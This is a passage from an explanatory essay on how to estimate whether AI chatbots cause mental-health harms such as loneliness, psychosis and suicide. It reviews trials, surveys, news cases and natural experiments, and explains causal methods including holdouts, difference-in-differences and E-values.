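If users and non-users are too different to compare, an evaluator might compare heavy users with light ones instead. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a 28-day trial with 981 people, shows how this can go wrong. The trial randomly assigned each participant to one of nine conditions, which combined three versions of ChatGPT (text, a neutral voice and a more engaging voice) with three kinds of conversation (personal, non-personal and open-ended). It did not randomly assign the amount of use, because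 participants could continue past the required five minutes a day for as long as they liked. Their average use ranged from one minute a day to almost 28.

People who chose to spend longer with the chatbot ended the month lonelier, socialised less and depended on it more, even after the team adjusted for their starting scores. The randomly assigned conditions made much less difference. After the team adjusted for time spent, people using either voice version were slightly less lonely than those using text, and people assigned personal topics were slightly lonelier than those who chose their own.

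Even these small differences are hard to interpret, because the assigned condition also affected how long people talked. They averaged 4.4 minutes a day with text and 6.2 with the engaging voice. Matching people on time therefore pairs a typical text user with a voice user who talked less than most, and the two may differ in ways that random assignment would otherwise have balanced.

A company's logs contain only the weaker kind of evidence, links between outcomes and how much people chose to use the chatbot. *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT*, from OpenAI and MIT Media Lab, describes such links as "not causal". It summarises both this trial and an analysis of nearly 40 million ChatGPT interactions. The trial also had no group without a chatbot. Average loneliness and socialising both fell slightly over the month, but Fang and colleagues point out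 that holidays or the season could explain both changes.

Heavy use is not always linked to poor outcomes. In their 2025 survey of Character.AI users, Zhang and colleagues found that more intensive users had higher well-being overall. Well-being was lower only among people who used the chatbots for companionship, and this link was stronger with more intensive use. An evaluator who ranked users by intensity alone would have concluded that Character.AI was good for its users.

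Identifying the people who use a chatbot for companionship is also difficult, because the size of the exposed group depends on the definition. When Zhang and colleagues asked for one main purpose, 11.8% chose companionship. When they asked people to describe their relationship with the chatbot, 51.0% used words such as "friend" or "partner". Among the 237 who shared their chats, 92.9% had at least one conversation that the team classed as companionship, though people willing to share their chats may not be typical.

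OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab found that emotional conversations were rare on ChatGPT and concentrated in a small group of users. An average can hide such a group. OpenAI reported that teenagers averaged just under 15 minutes a day, but that could mean 98% of them spent 10 minutes and 2% spent four hours. The 2% would then account for about a third of the total time.

### After the conversation ends

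A chatbot's logs do not show what happens to users after they stop using it. If someone who has been writing about suicide for weeks sends no more messages, they may have recovered, moved to another chatbot or died, and the record is the same in each case. A company usually learns of a death only if somebody reports it. Relatives have a strong reason to report it if they find a disturbing transcript, but may see no reason to if they find that the chatbot had urged the person to get help.

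NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) is about a 29-year-old woman who confided her suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT before her death, but not to her therapist, her parents or her best friend. Her conversations can show what she disclosed and how the chatbot replied, but not whether, without ChatGPT, she would have told her mother or no one. If she would have told her mother, the chatbot's effect on her would look much worse than if she would have told no one.

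Researchers can contact users again later, but many don't respond. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team behind the Character.AI survey followed 1,182 users for about a year. Only 439 answered the second survey, mostly because the others had left the recruitment website. Those who had used the chatbots most intensively were less likely to return, as were those with higher well-being. The study missed some of the harm if heavy users dropped out because their lives had got worse, and it overstates users' unhappiness if contented users lost interest in surveys. The team could adjust only for differences it had measured.

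Among those who returned, using the chatbots more at the start had no direct link with well-being a year later. People who were still heavily engaged at the end had lower well-being, apparently because they spent less time with others in person. But the researchers measured time with others only in the second survey, alongside well-being and current use. The results would fit equally well if people had become depressed, stopped seeing friends and then turned to Character.AI, or if using Character.AI had led them to see friends less.

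### Thirty-six cases in the news

News reports include outcomes that usage logs leave out, but they cover very few people, whom journalists choose because their stories are newsworthy. Hudon (2026), in *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*, reviewed 71 articles that described a total of 36 cases of psychiatric crisis after chatbot use. Where the articles gave enough detail to classify the outcome, 57% concerned a death by suicide. Hudon warns that the review has no count of all the users from whom the cases came, so none of its percentages measures a user's risk.

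The percentages describe articles, not people, so a death that ten newspapers covered counts ten times. ChatGPT appears in 51 of the 71 articles, but it has far more users than most of its rivals. Where the outcome was known, 90% of articles about minors concerned a death, compared with 49% of articles about adults. A newspaper is much less likely to hear about a 15-year-old who spent a week in hospital, so this difference may not mean that chatbots are deadlier for teenagers.

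Lawsuits seem to have determined much of the coverage. Of the 45 articles for which Hudon could code legal action, 42 mentioned a suit. Lawyers take the cases that look strongest and give reporters a named victim, a defendant and transcripts. The articles also leave out much of what an evaluator would want to know. More than half did not report whether the person had a history of mental illness, only four mentioned any other explanation, and only one relied mainly on police or medical records.

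Like the chat logs that Moore and colleagues studied, these cases can show how such conversations develop, but not whether chatbots have raised or lowered the number of crises. At the rate assumed above, 120,000 of ChatGPT's weekly users would die by suicide in a year if it had no effect on anyone. A 1% change in that number would mean 1,200 more or fewer deaths, and newspapers could find 36 disturbing cases either way.

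### The invented population with users at higher risk

Confounding can ruin the estimate even if an evaluator knows exactly who used the chatbot and who came to harm. So far, the 400,000 chatbot users and 600,000 non-users in the invented population have had the same base risk of 0.1%. Now suppose that users are lonelier and have a base risk of 0.13%, which is 1.3 times that of non-users.

The chatbot still multiplies users' risk by 1.5, raising it to 0.195%, so they have 780 cases. The non-users still have 600. An evaluator who compares the two groups finds a risk ratio of 1.95, because users' risk was already 1.3 times that of non-users before the chatbot multiplied it by 1.5. Without the chatbot or any substitute, users would have had 520 cases. With the first mix of substitutes, whose average risk ratio is 1.3, they would have had 676.

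| Calculation | Cases attributed to the chatbot | Share of all 1,380 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Observed ratio of 1.95 in Levin's formula | 380 | 27.5% |
| Correct figure, compared with using nothing | 260 | 18.8% |
| Adjusted ratio of 1.5 in Levin's formula | 230 | 16.7% |
| Correct figure, compared with the substitutes | 104 | 7.5% |

The naive figure is more than three times the chatbot's marginal harm. Of the overcount of 276 cases, 120 come from confounding and 156 from ignoring the substitutes. Putting the true ratio of 1.5 into Levin's formula gives 16.7% instead of the correct 18.8%, an underestimate like the one in the blood-pressure example.

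If users were instead healthier than other people, with 0.6 times the base risk, they would have 360 cases. This would be a lower rate than among non-users, but the same users would have had only 312 cases with the substitutes.

The evaluator can see only the combined figure of 1.95, not the 1.3 and 1.5 that produce it, and other pairs of numbers would produce the same figure. Every row below has 780 cases among users, 600 among non-users, and the same mix of substitutes.

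| Users' own base risk, compared with non-users | Chatbot's true risk ratio | Users' cases with the substitutes | Cases the chatbot adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 1.95 | 520 | 260 |
| 1.3 times as high | 1.50 | 676 | 104 |
| 1.5 times as high | 1.30 | 780 | 0 |
| 1.95 times as high | 1.00 | 1,014 | −234 |

In the first row, the chatbot adds 260 cases a year, and in the last it prevents 234. More records of the same kind would make the 1.95 figure more precise, but they wouldn't make any row more likely than the others.

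## How to draw causal estimates from deployment data

To tell those rows apart, an evaluator needs some people to use the chatbot more than others for a reason unrelated to how lonely or ill they are. A company can create such a difference through random assignment, and a ban or an outage may also create one. Otherwise, the evaluator has to compare people who chose to use the chatbot more with people who chose to use it less, and adjust for whatever the records contain about them. The table lists the main methods, strongest first.

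| Method | What it compares the chatbot with | What must be true | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random rollout or holdout | Usually an older or less protected version of itself | Both groups' harms are equally easy to count | Users leave and the logs lose them |
| Sudden change in access | Whatever people turn to, often a rival | Nothing else changed at the same time | The change is brief, or users evade it |
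| Difference-in-differences | The same, after subtracting the trend in an unaffected group | Both groups would have followed the same trend | Some other event affects only one group |
| Instrumental variable | What people use when nothing nudges them towards the chatbot | The nudge affects harm only through chatbot use | A small flaw becomes a large error |
| Adjusted comparison that imitates a trial | Lighter use, or no AI | Researchers measured every important difference | Hidden confounding |

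### Rollouts and holdout groups

Companies often give a new model or feature to a random share of accounts before releasing it to everyone else. They can also keep a holdout group, a random set of accounts that stays on the old version for months so that slow effects have time to appear. They need a record of which account got which version, and a measure of harm that works equally well for both.

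A rollout test can't measure harm relative to search, because everyone in it has a chatbot. In the earlier comparison of five baselines, the new model led to 40 fewer cases a year than the company's previous model, but 80 more than the web before language models. Even a perfect rollout test would detect only the reduction of 40. If the holdout group lacks only one safeguard, the test measures the effect of that safeguard.

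The company would have to randomise access to the chatbot to compare it with its substitutes. It could open the service in randomly chosen towns first, or randomly vary how many free messages people get before they have to wait. Someone who runs out of messages has to search the web, try a rival chatbot, ring a friend or give up. Varying the message limit would measure the effect of losing a few messages a day, which may differ from the effect of losing the chatbot altogether.

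Random assignment no longer ensures a fair comparison if the company loses track of users who leave. In the earlier example of a safeguard that annoyed a tenth of users, the company's records would show 87 fewer cases of harm, although the safeguard prevented only 7. The other 80 cases happened to people who had moved to a riskier rival.

Users also affect one another, which statisticians call interference. A woman in the holdout group may read an answer that her sister got from the new version, which shrinks the difference between the groups. Assigning whole cities to one version reduces interference but requires more people. If cities' underlying suicide rates typically differ by a quarter, and each city has 100,000 users, the test needs nearly twice as many people as one that assigns users individually.

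The company may also replace both models before a year-long holdout ends. Stanford HAI's *The complexities of governing mental health AI* raises this problem for chatbot safety research in general.

### Bans, age limits and retired models

A ban, an outage or a policy change alters people's access to a chatbot on a date they did not choose. For example, OpenAI opened ChatGPT Search to people without accounts, though the study of that change measured searching rather than harm. To estimate the effect on harm, an evaluator needs the date and a daily or weekly count of harm, and has to assume that nothing else changed the count at the same time.

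Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT for about a month in the spring of 2023. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) reported that Italian software developers' output fell by about half for two business days and then recovered, while people quickly turned to tools that bypass internet restrictions. Their revised version, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), found that the effects varied with developers' experience. *Beyond Code* (2025) estimated the immediate fall in productivity at 8.7%. Olin Business School's *A cautionary tale* (2023) describes a study of Italian companies' share prices. No published study seems to have used the ban to estimate harm to users.

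A study of Italy's month-long ChatGPT ban would probably have detected no effect on suicide. Italy has roughly 4,000 suicides a year, or about 330 a month, and a count that size typically varies by about 18 through chance alone. If 5% of Italians had been using ChatGPT and it had raised their risk by 10%, the ban would have prevented one or two deaths.

Evasion makes such effects even harder to detect. *Beyond Code* explains that people who kept using ChatGPT through a virtual private network still count as affected by the ban, which dilutes the estimate. If half the users got around the ban, the measured effect would be about half the true effect.

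Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots on 25 November 2025. This could be a better test, because the restriction has lasted and applies to the users people worry about most. But *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026) describes the company's enforcement of age limits as weak, since a teenager can sign up with a false age. Nobody appears to have published an estimate of the restriction's effect on self-harm or any other serious outcome. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) quotes users who wanted protection for minors but thought restrictions had also removed comfort and creative play. Their accounts suggest the restriction could have either reduced or increased harm.

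When a company retires a model, researchers can compare it with its successor. OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default in August 2025, restored it for paying users after protests, and withdrew it in early 2026. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) treats the August switch as a natural experiment, but it measured only the language of posts from the first 48 hours. Attachment to the old model appeared in 78.4% of posts in Japanese and 38.2% of posts in English. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) collects messages from users who mourned the model as a lost friend. According to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), no earlier published study had tested users' claims about the two models.

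The closest thing to a harm estimate comes from Replika, which removed its erotic role-play feature in early 2023. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) found that users felt their companion had lost its identity, and that many grieved. Their grief is a real harm from the change, but it does not show whether the companion had made them better or worse off, because people can miss something that was bad for them. Studies of outages would have the same difficulty, and none seems to have measured harm either.

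### Subtracting the trend

Harm may rise or fall after a ban for reasons that have nothing to do with it. The difference-in-differences method subtracts the change in a group that the ban did not affect. Suppose that hospital visits for self-harm among 17-year-olds fall from 500 to 450 per 100,000 in the year after an app bans minors. Among 19-year-olds, who can still use it, visits fall from 400 to 380. The estimated effect is

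(450 − 500) − (380 − 400) = −30 per 100,000.

If 40% of 17-year-olds used the app and half of them evaded the ban, 20% lost access. If the ban affected nobody else, a drop of 30 visits per 100,000 across all 17-year-olds means a drop of 30/0.2, or 150 per 100,000, among those who lost access. This figure compares the app with whatever those teenagers did instead, including using other companion apps.

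The method assumes that the two groups would have followed parallel trends without the ban. An evaluator can check whether the trends were parallel in earlier years, but not whether they would have stayed parallel. If schools banned phones that same autumn, 17-year-olds' visits might have fallen anyway.

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, applied this method to Reddit posts. They identified people who wrote about "my Replika" and compared their posts from the year before and the year after they first contributed to a Replika forum. They matched these people with three other groups on past activity, vocabulary and signs of distress, leaving 1,984 Replika users. A classifier then estimated the share of each person's posts that contained signs of suicidal thoughts.

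| Comparison group | Extra rise in suicidal language among Replika users | Extra rise in lonely language |
|---|---|---|
| People who posted about ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini | 1.39 percentage points | 0.58 points |
| People who posted about voice assistants such as Alexa | 0.95 points | 0.58 points |
| People who did not post about AI assistants | 0.61 points | 0.44 points |

The estimate for suicidal language more than doubles depending on the baseline. All three comparisons point towards harm, but the evidence is weaker than their agreement suggests. The date marks when someone first posted about Replika, which may be long after they started using it. A person might also join the forum because their life is getting worse, and joining could itself change how they write, since loneliness is a natural subject there.

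Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't correct for events that affect only one group partway through. They chose their Replika users from posts beginning in January 2023, just before the company removed erotic role play. Some of those people probably arrived to complain about losing a partner, so part of the increase could come from losing the feature rather than from using the app.

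### Using something that nudges people towards the chatbot

An instrumental variable is something that changes how many people use the chatbot but affects harm in no other way. The clearest example is encouragement to use the chatbot, given to people at random. Without an experiment, researchers have to look for something similar, as Blank and colleagues did by using households' 2021 browsing to predict who would adopt ChatGPT.

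Suppose a phone company gives its customers a free chatbot subscription, and 50% of them use the chatbot, compared with 40% of a rival company's customers. Over a year, 132 per 100,000 of the first company's customers are harmed, against 130 per 100,000 of the rival's. Dividing the difference in harm, 2 per 100,000, by the difference in use, 0.1, as in the encouragement example, gives an effect of 20 per 100,000 users. That matches the original invented population, where the chatbot added 80 cases among 400,000 users.

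The division also magnifies errors. If the first company's customers were slightly poorer and would have had 2 more cases per 100,000 anyway, the true effect would be zero. Researchers can check whether the offer increased chatbot use, but they can't prove that the offer had no other connection with harm.

As in an encouragement trial, the estimate leaves out people who would have used the chatbot anyway. For those who started because of the offer, it compares the chatbot with whatever they would otherwise have used, often the free version of a rival.

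### Imitating a trial

If no outside event changed people's access, researchers can describe the trial they would have run and use existing records to imitate it. They decide who would have been eligible, when each person's follow-up starts and which kinds of use to compare. They give more weight to some people so that users and non-users resemble each other in everything the records contain. Ideally, the users they include are just starting to use a chatbot, because people harmed by earlier use may have already stopped.

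*Emulated trial of artificial intelligence use and subsequent depressive outcomes* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026) used three waves of an American survey from June 2024 to January 2025. Of 19,099 adults, 15% used generative AI at least several times a week. These users' scores on a standard depression questionnaire, which runs from 0 to 27, were later 0.18 points lower than the other adults' scores, with an interval from 0.94 lower to 0.59 higher.

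By contrast, *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults*, an earlier survey that Perlis also led, found that daily users had 30% greater odds of at least moderate depression. If 20% of other people were that depressed, about 25% of daily users would be. Perlis's team now thinks confounding may explain the earlier result, according to HMP Global Learning Network's *US study finds no link between AI use and depression*.

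The newer study is better evidence on whether AI use causes depression because it follows the same people over time, but it does not settle the question. Only 16.3% of participants returned for the follow-up, and weighting can correct only for differences that the survey measured. The study recorded how often people already used AI, so it could miss any harm that came soon after they started. Its comparison group includes both people who used AI less often and people who never used it, and the study does not separate use at work from use for comfort. The result is reassuring about average depression among adults, but it can't rule out serious harm to a small group, as Perlis and colleagues point out.

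### Checks for hidden confounding

One check is to look at an outcome the chatbot could not have affected, which epidemiologists call a negative control. Harm that happened before the chatbot existed works well. In the version of the invented population where users are lonelier, a researcher checking records from 2021 would find that future users already came to harm 1.3 times as often as other people. Dividing the observed ratio of 1.95 by 1.3 gives 1.5, the chatbot's true ratio.

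This correction works only if the gap between the groups stayed the same. For example, a man who turned to the chatbot after his divorce in 2025 may have looked well in 2021. The control outcome must also share the hidden cause with the harm being measured. Finding that users and non-users are injured equally often as passengers in car crashes does little to show that they are equally lonely.

The E-value, which Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding introduced in 2017, measures how strong a hidden cause would have to be to explain away a result. For a risk ratio above 1, it is

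E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)).

For a risk ratio of 1.95, the E-value is 1.95 + √(1.95 × 0.95), or about 3.3. This means a hidden factor could produce the whole association if it multiplied the risk of harm by 3.3 and was 3.3 times as common among users as in the comparison group. If the factor had a larger effect on risk, a smaller difference in how common it was would be enough. A factor that multiplied the risk of suicide by ten, as a history of severe illness might, would need to be only about 2.2 times as common among users.

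The standard E-value measures how strong confounding would have to be to reduce the ratio to 1, which assumes that users would otherwise use nothing. The first mix of substitutes has an average ratio of 1.3, so confounding only has to reduce 1.95 to 1.3 to eliminate the marginal harm. The E-value for 1.95/1.3, or 1.5, is about 2.4. A result that looks robust when the comparison is with using nothing may therefore be much more fragile when the comparison is with the substitutes.

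### How many people a study of suicide needs

Suppose that 14 in every 100,000 people die by suicide each year, roughly the American rate, and that an evaluator wants to detect a rise of 10%, to 15.4. Researchers usually want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size, and accept a 5% risk of a false alarm. The number of person-years needed in each group is then about

n = 7.85 × (r₁ + r₂) / (r₁ − r₂)²,

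where r₁ and r₂ are the two yearly rates. Putting in 0.00014 and 0.000154 gives about 12 million. We would expect some 1,650 deaths in one group and 1,815 in the other.

Detecting smaller effects requires far larger groups. If a new way of responding to users in crisis could affect one suicide in 20 and prevented a fifth of those, suicides among all users would fall by only 1%. Detecting that drop would take about 1.1 billion person-years in each group. For comparison, *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) reports that ChatGPT has more than 900 million weekly users.

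A company could study fewer people by choosing those at high risk. If it selects users who have recently shown signs of suicidal planning, and 1% of them would die within a year, detecting a 10% change in that rate takes about 165,000 people in each group. The company has to select users before assigning them to chatbot versions, because a new version might change who mentions suicide.

For the largest chatbots, finding enough users is easier than counting deaths. If OpenAI released a safeguard to all 900 million users in random order over four weeks, it would have about 35 million person-years with the safeguard and as many without it. That is enough to detect a 10% change in deaths, provided the effect appears within days and someone can find out who died. If the company learned of only one death in ten, it would need ten times as many person-years.

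### Whether to withhold a safeguard

A holdout group leaves some people without the safeguard. If the comparison group is very large, a holdout needs only about 6 million people for a year to detect a 10% change in deaths. But if the safeguard does reduce deaths by 10%, about 84 people in the holdout would die whom it would have saved. No ethics committee should approve such a holdout if clinicians already have good reason to think the safeguard works.

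Companies often don't know whether their safeguards prevent harm or cause it. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (2026) argues that a chatbot that cuts off a conversation with someone in crisis may itself cause harm. Stokel-Walker, in *AI driven psychosis and suicide are on the rise*, reports a concern that barring chatbots from talking to distressed people could push some towards greater harm or towards overstretched services. A safeguard that raised the suicide rate by 10% among 900 million users would cause about 12,600 additional deaths a year, and without a comparison group the company might never notice.

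Releasing a safeguard to users in random order is easier to justify than a long holdout. If a company has to introduce the change gradually anyway, choosing at random who gets it first adds no delay. An independent board could watch the results and end the test early if one group did clearly worse.

### Outcomes that stand in for deaths

Researchers can also measure outcomes more common than death. If hospital visits for self-harm are 20 times as frequent as suicides, detecting a 10% change takes about 600,000 person-years in each group, instead of 12 million for suicides. Classifier flags and clicks on a crisis line's number are even more common, but they are less direct measures of harm.

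A proxy is useful only if a change that improves it also reduces the harm, and this needs testing. *The Impact of Suicide Hotlines on Health* studied the launch of America's 988 crisis line in July 2022. It used difference-in-differences to compare states whose call centres had been leaving many calls unanswered with states that had been leaving fewer. After the launch, the first group answered many more calls, but suicides did not detectably fall. The estimates were precise enough to rule out even modest short-run reductions.

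Another study, covered by Scientific American, found fewer suicides among young adults than earlier trends predicted. An expert quoted there warned that states with higher 988 use may also have invested more in other prevention. Neither study shows that crisis calls are useless to the people who make them, but a chatbot company can't assume that more clicks on a crisis number will mean fewer deaths among its users.

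### Who holds the data

Chatbot companies know what users wrote, when they wrote it and which version of the chatbot answered. Character.AI, for instance, stores every exchange on its servers, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026). But companies seldom know which users went to hospital or died. Hospitals and death registries record those outcomes but don't have the conversations.

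In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, researchers at Vanderbilt University Medical Center searched medical notes from December 2022 to April 2026 for AI-related words and kept patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder. For cases in which a chatbot seemed to have worsened the psychosis, two of the researchers judged whether it had brought on new symptoms or amplified old ones. Such a search finds only the chatbot use that clinicians wrote down. Shaddy Saba, a social worker quoted by Mills Rodrigo, wants clinicians to ask patients about it routinely.

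Linking the company's records to the health service's would fill the gap. Each could send coded identities to an independent body, which would match them and give researchers a table without names. For a rollout test, researchers would need only each person's assigned version and later diagnoses, so nobody would have to read any conversations. Some accounts would fail to match, especially those opened under a false name. If this happened equally often in both groups, it would reduce the study's statistical power but would not bias the risk ratio.

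Asking users for consent would protect them better, but those with the most to hide might refuse. Their caution would be reasonable, since a company could later try to sell their conversations. Character.AI is in bankruptcy, and Jones (2026) explains in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* that its models, training data and users' private conversations were all for sale. An auction was due on 1 December 2026. Constantin (2026) reports in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* that the conversations included those of 2.1 million minors and that 42 attorneys general objected to the sale.

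Researchers outside the companies mostly have to rely on accounts that people volunteer. The Human Line Project, a Canadian group, has collected almost 450 accounts of delusional spirals and helped supply the chat logs that Moore and colleagues studied. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analyses 185 reports from users and people close to them, four of which describe a suicide. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) searched a public database of AI incidents for self-harm linked to chatbots and, after removing duplicates and general warnings, found only one individual case for 2024 and three for 2025. None of these collections includes a comparison group.

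Public posts can at least give early warning. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) found that posts about emotional involvement with ChatGPT began to rise in May 2024, shortly after GPT-4o's release and long before OpenAI announced any action on mental health. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) proposes collecting users' reports systematically, so that patterns are harder to dismiss as a few odd cases. Such reports would help researchers decide which harms to study.

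California's companion chatbot law, in force since January 2026, requires companies to report to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. The Stanford Center for Digital Health's *AI Safety* calls for more standardised measurement and closer coordination between companies, researchers and regulators. Eric Lin, a Stanford psychiatrist quoted by Mills Rodrigo, wants companies to release more data so that lawmakers can make better-informed decisions. A state office that received only a single total could not tell whether a safeguard had worked, but even totals could be useful if companies reported them separately for each randomly assigned group, along with each group's size.
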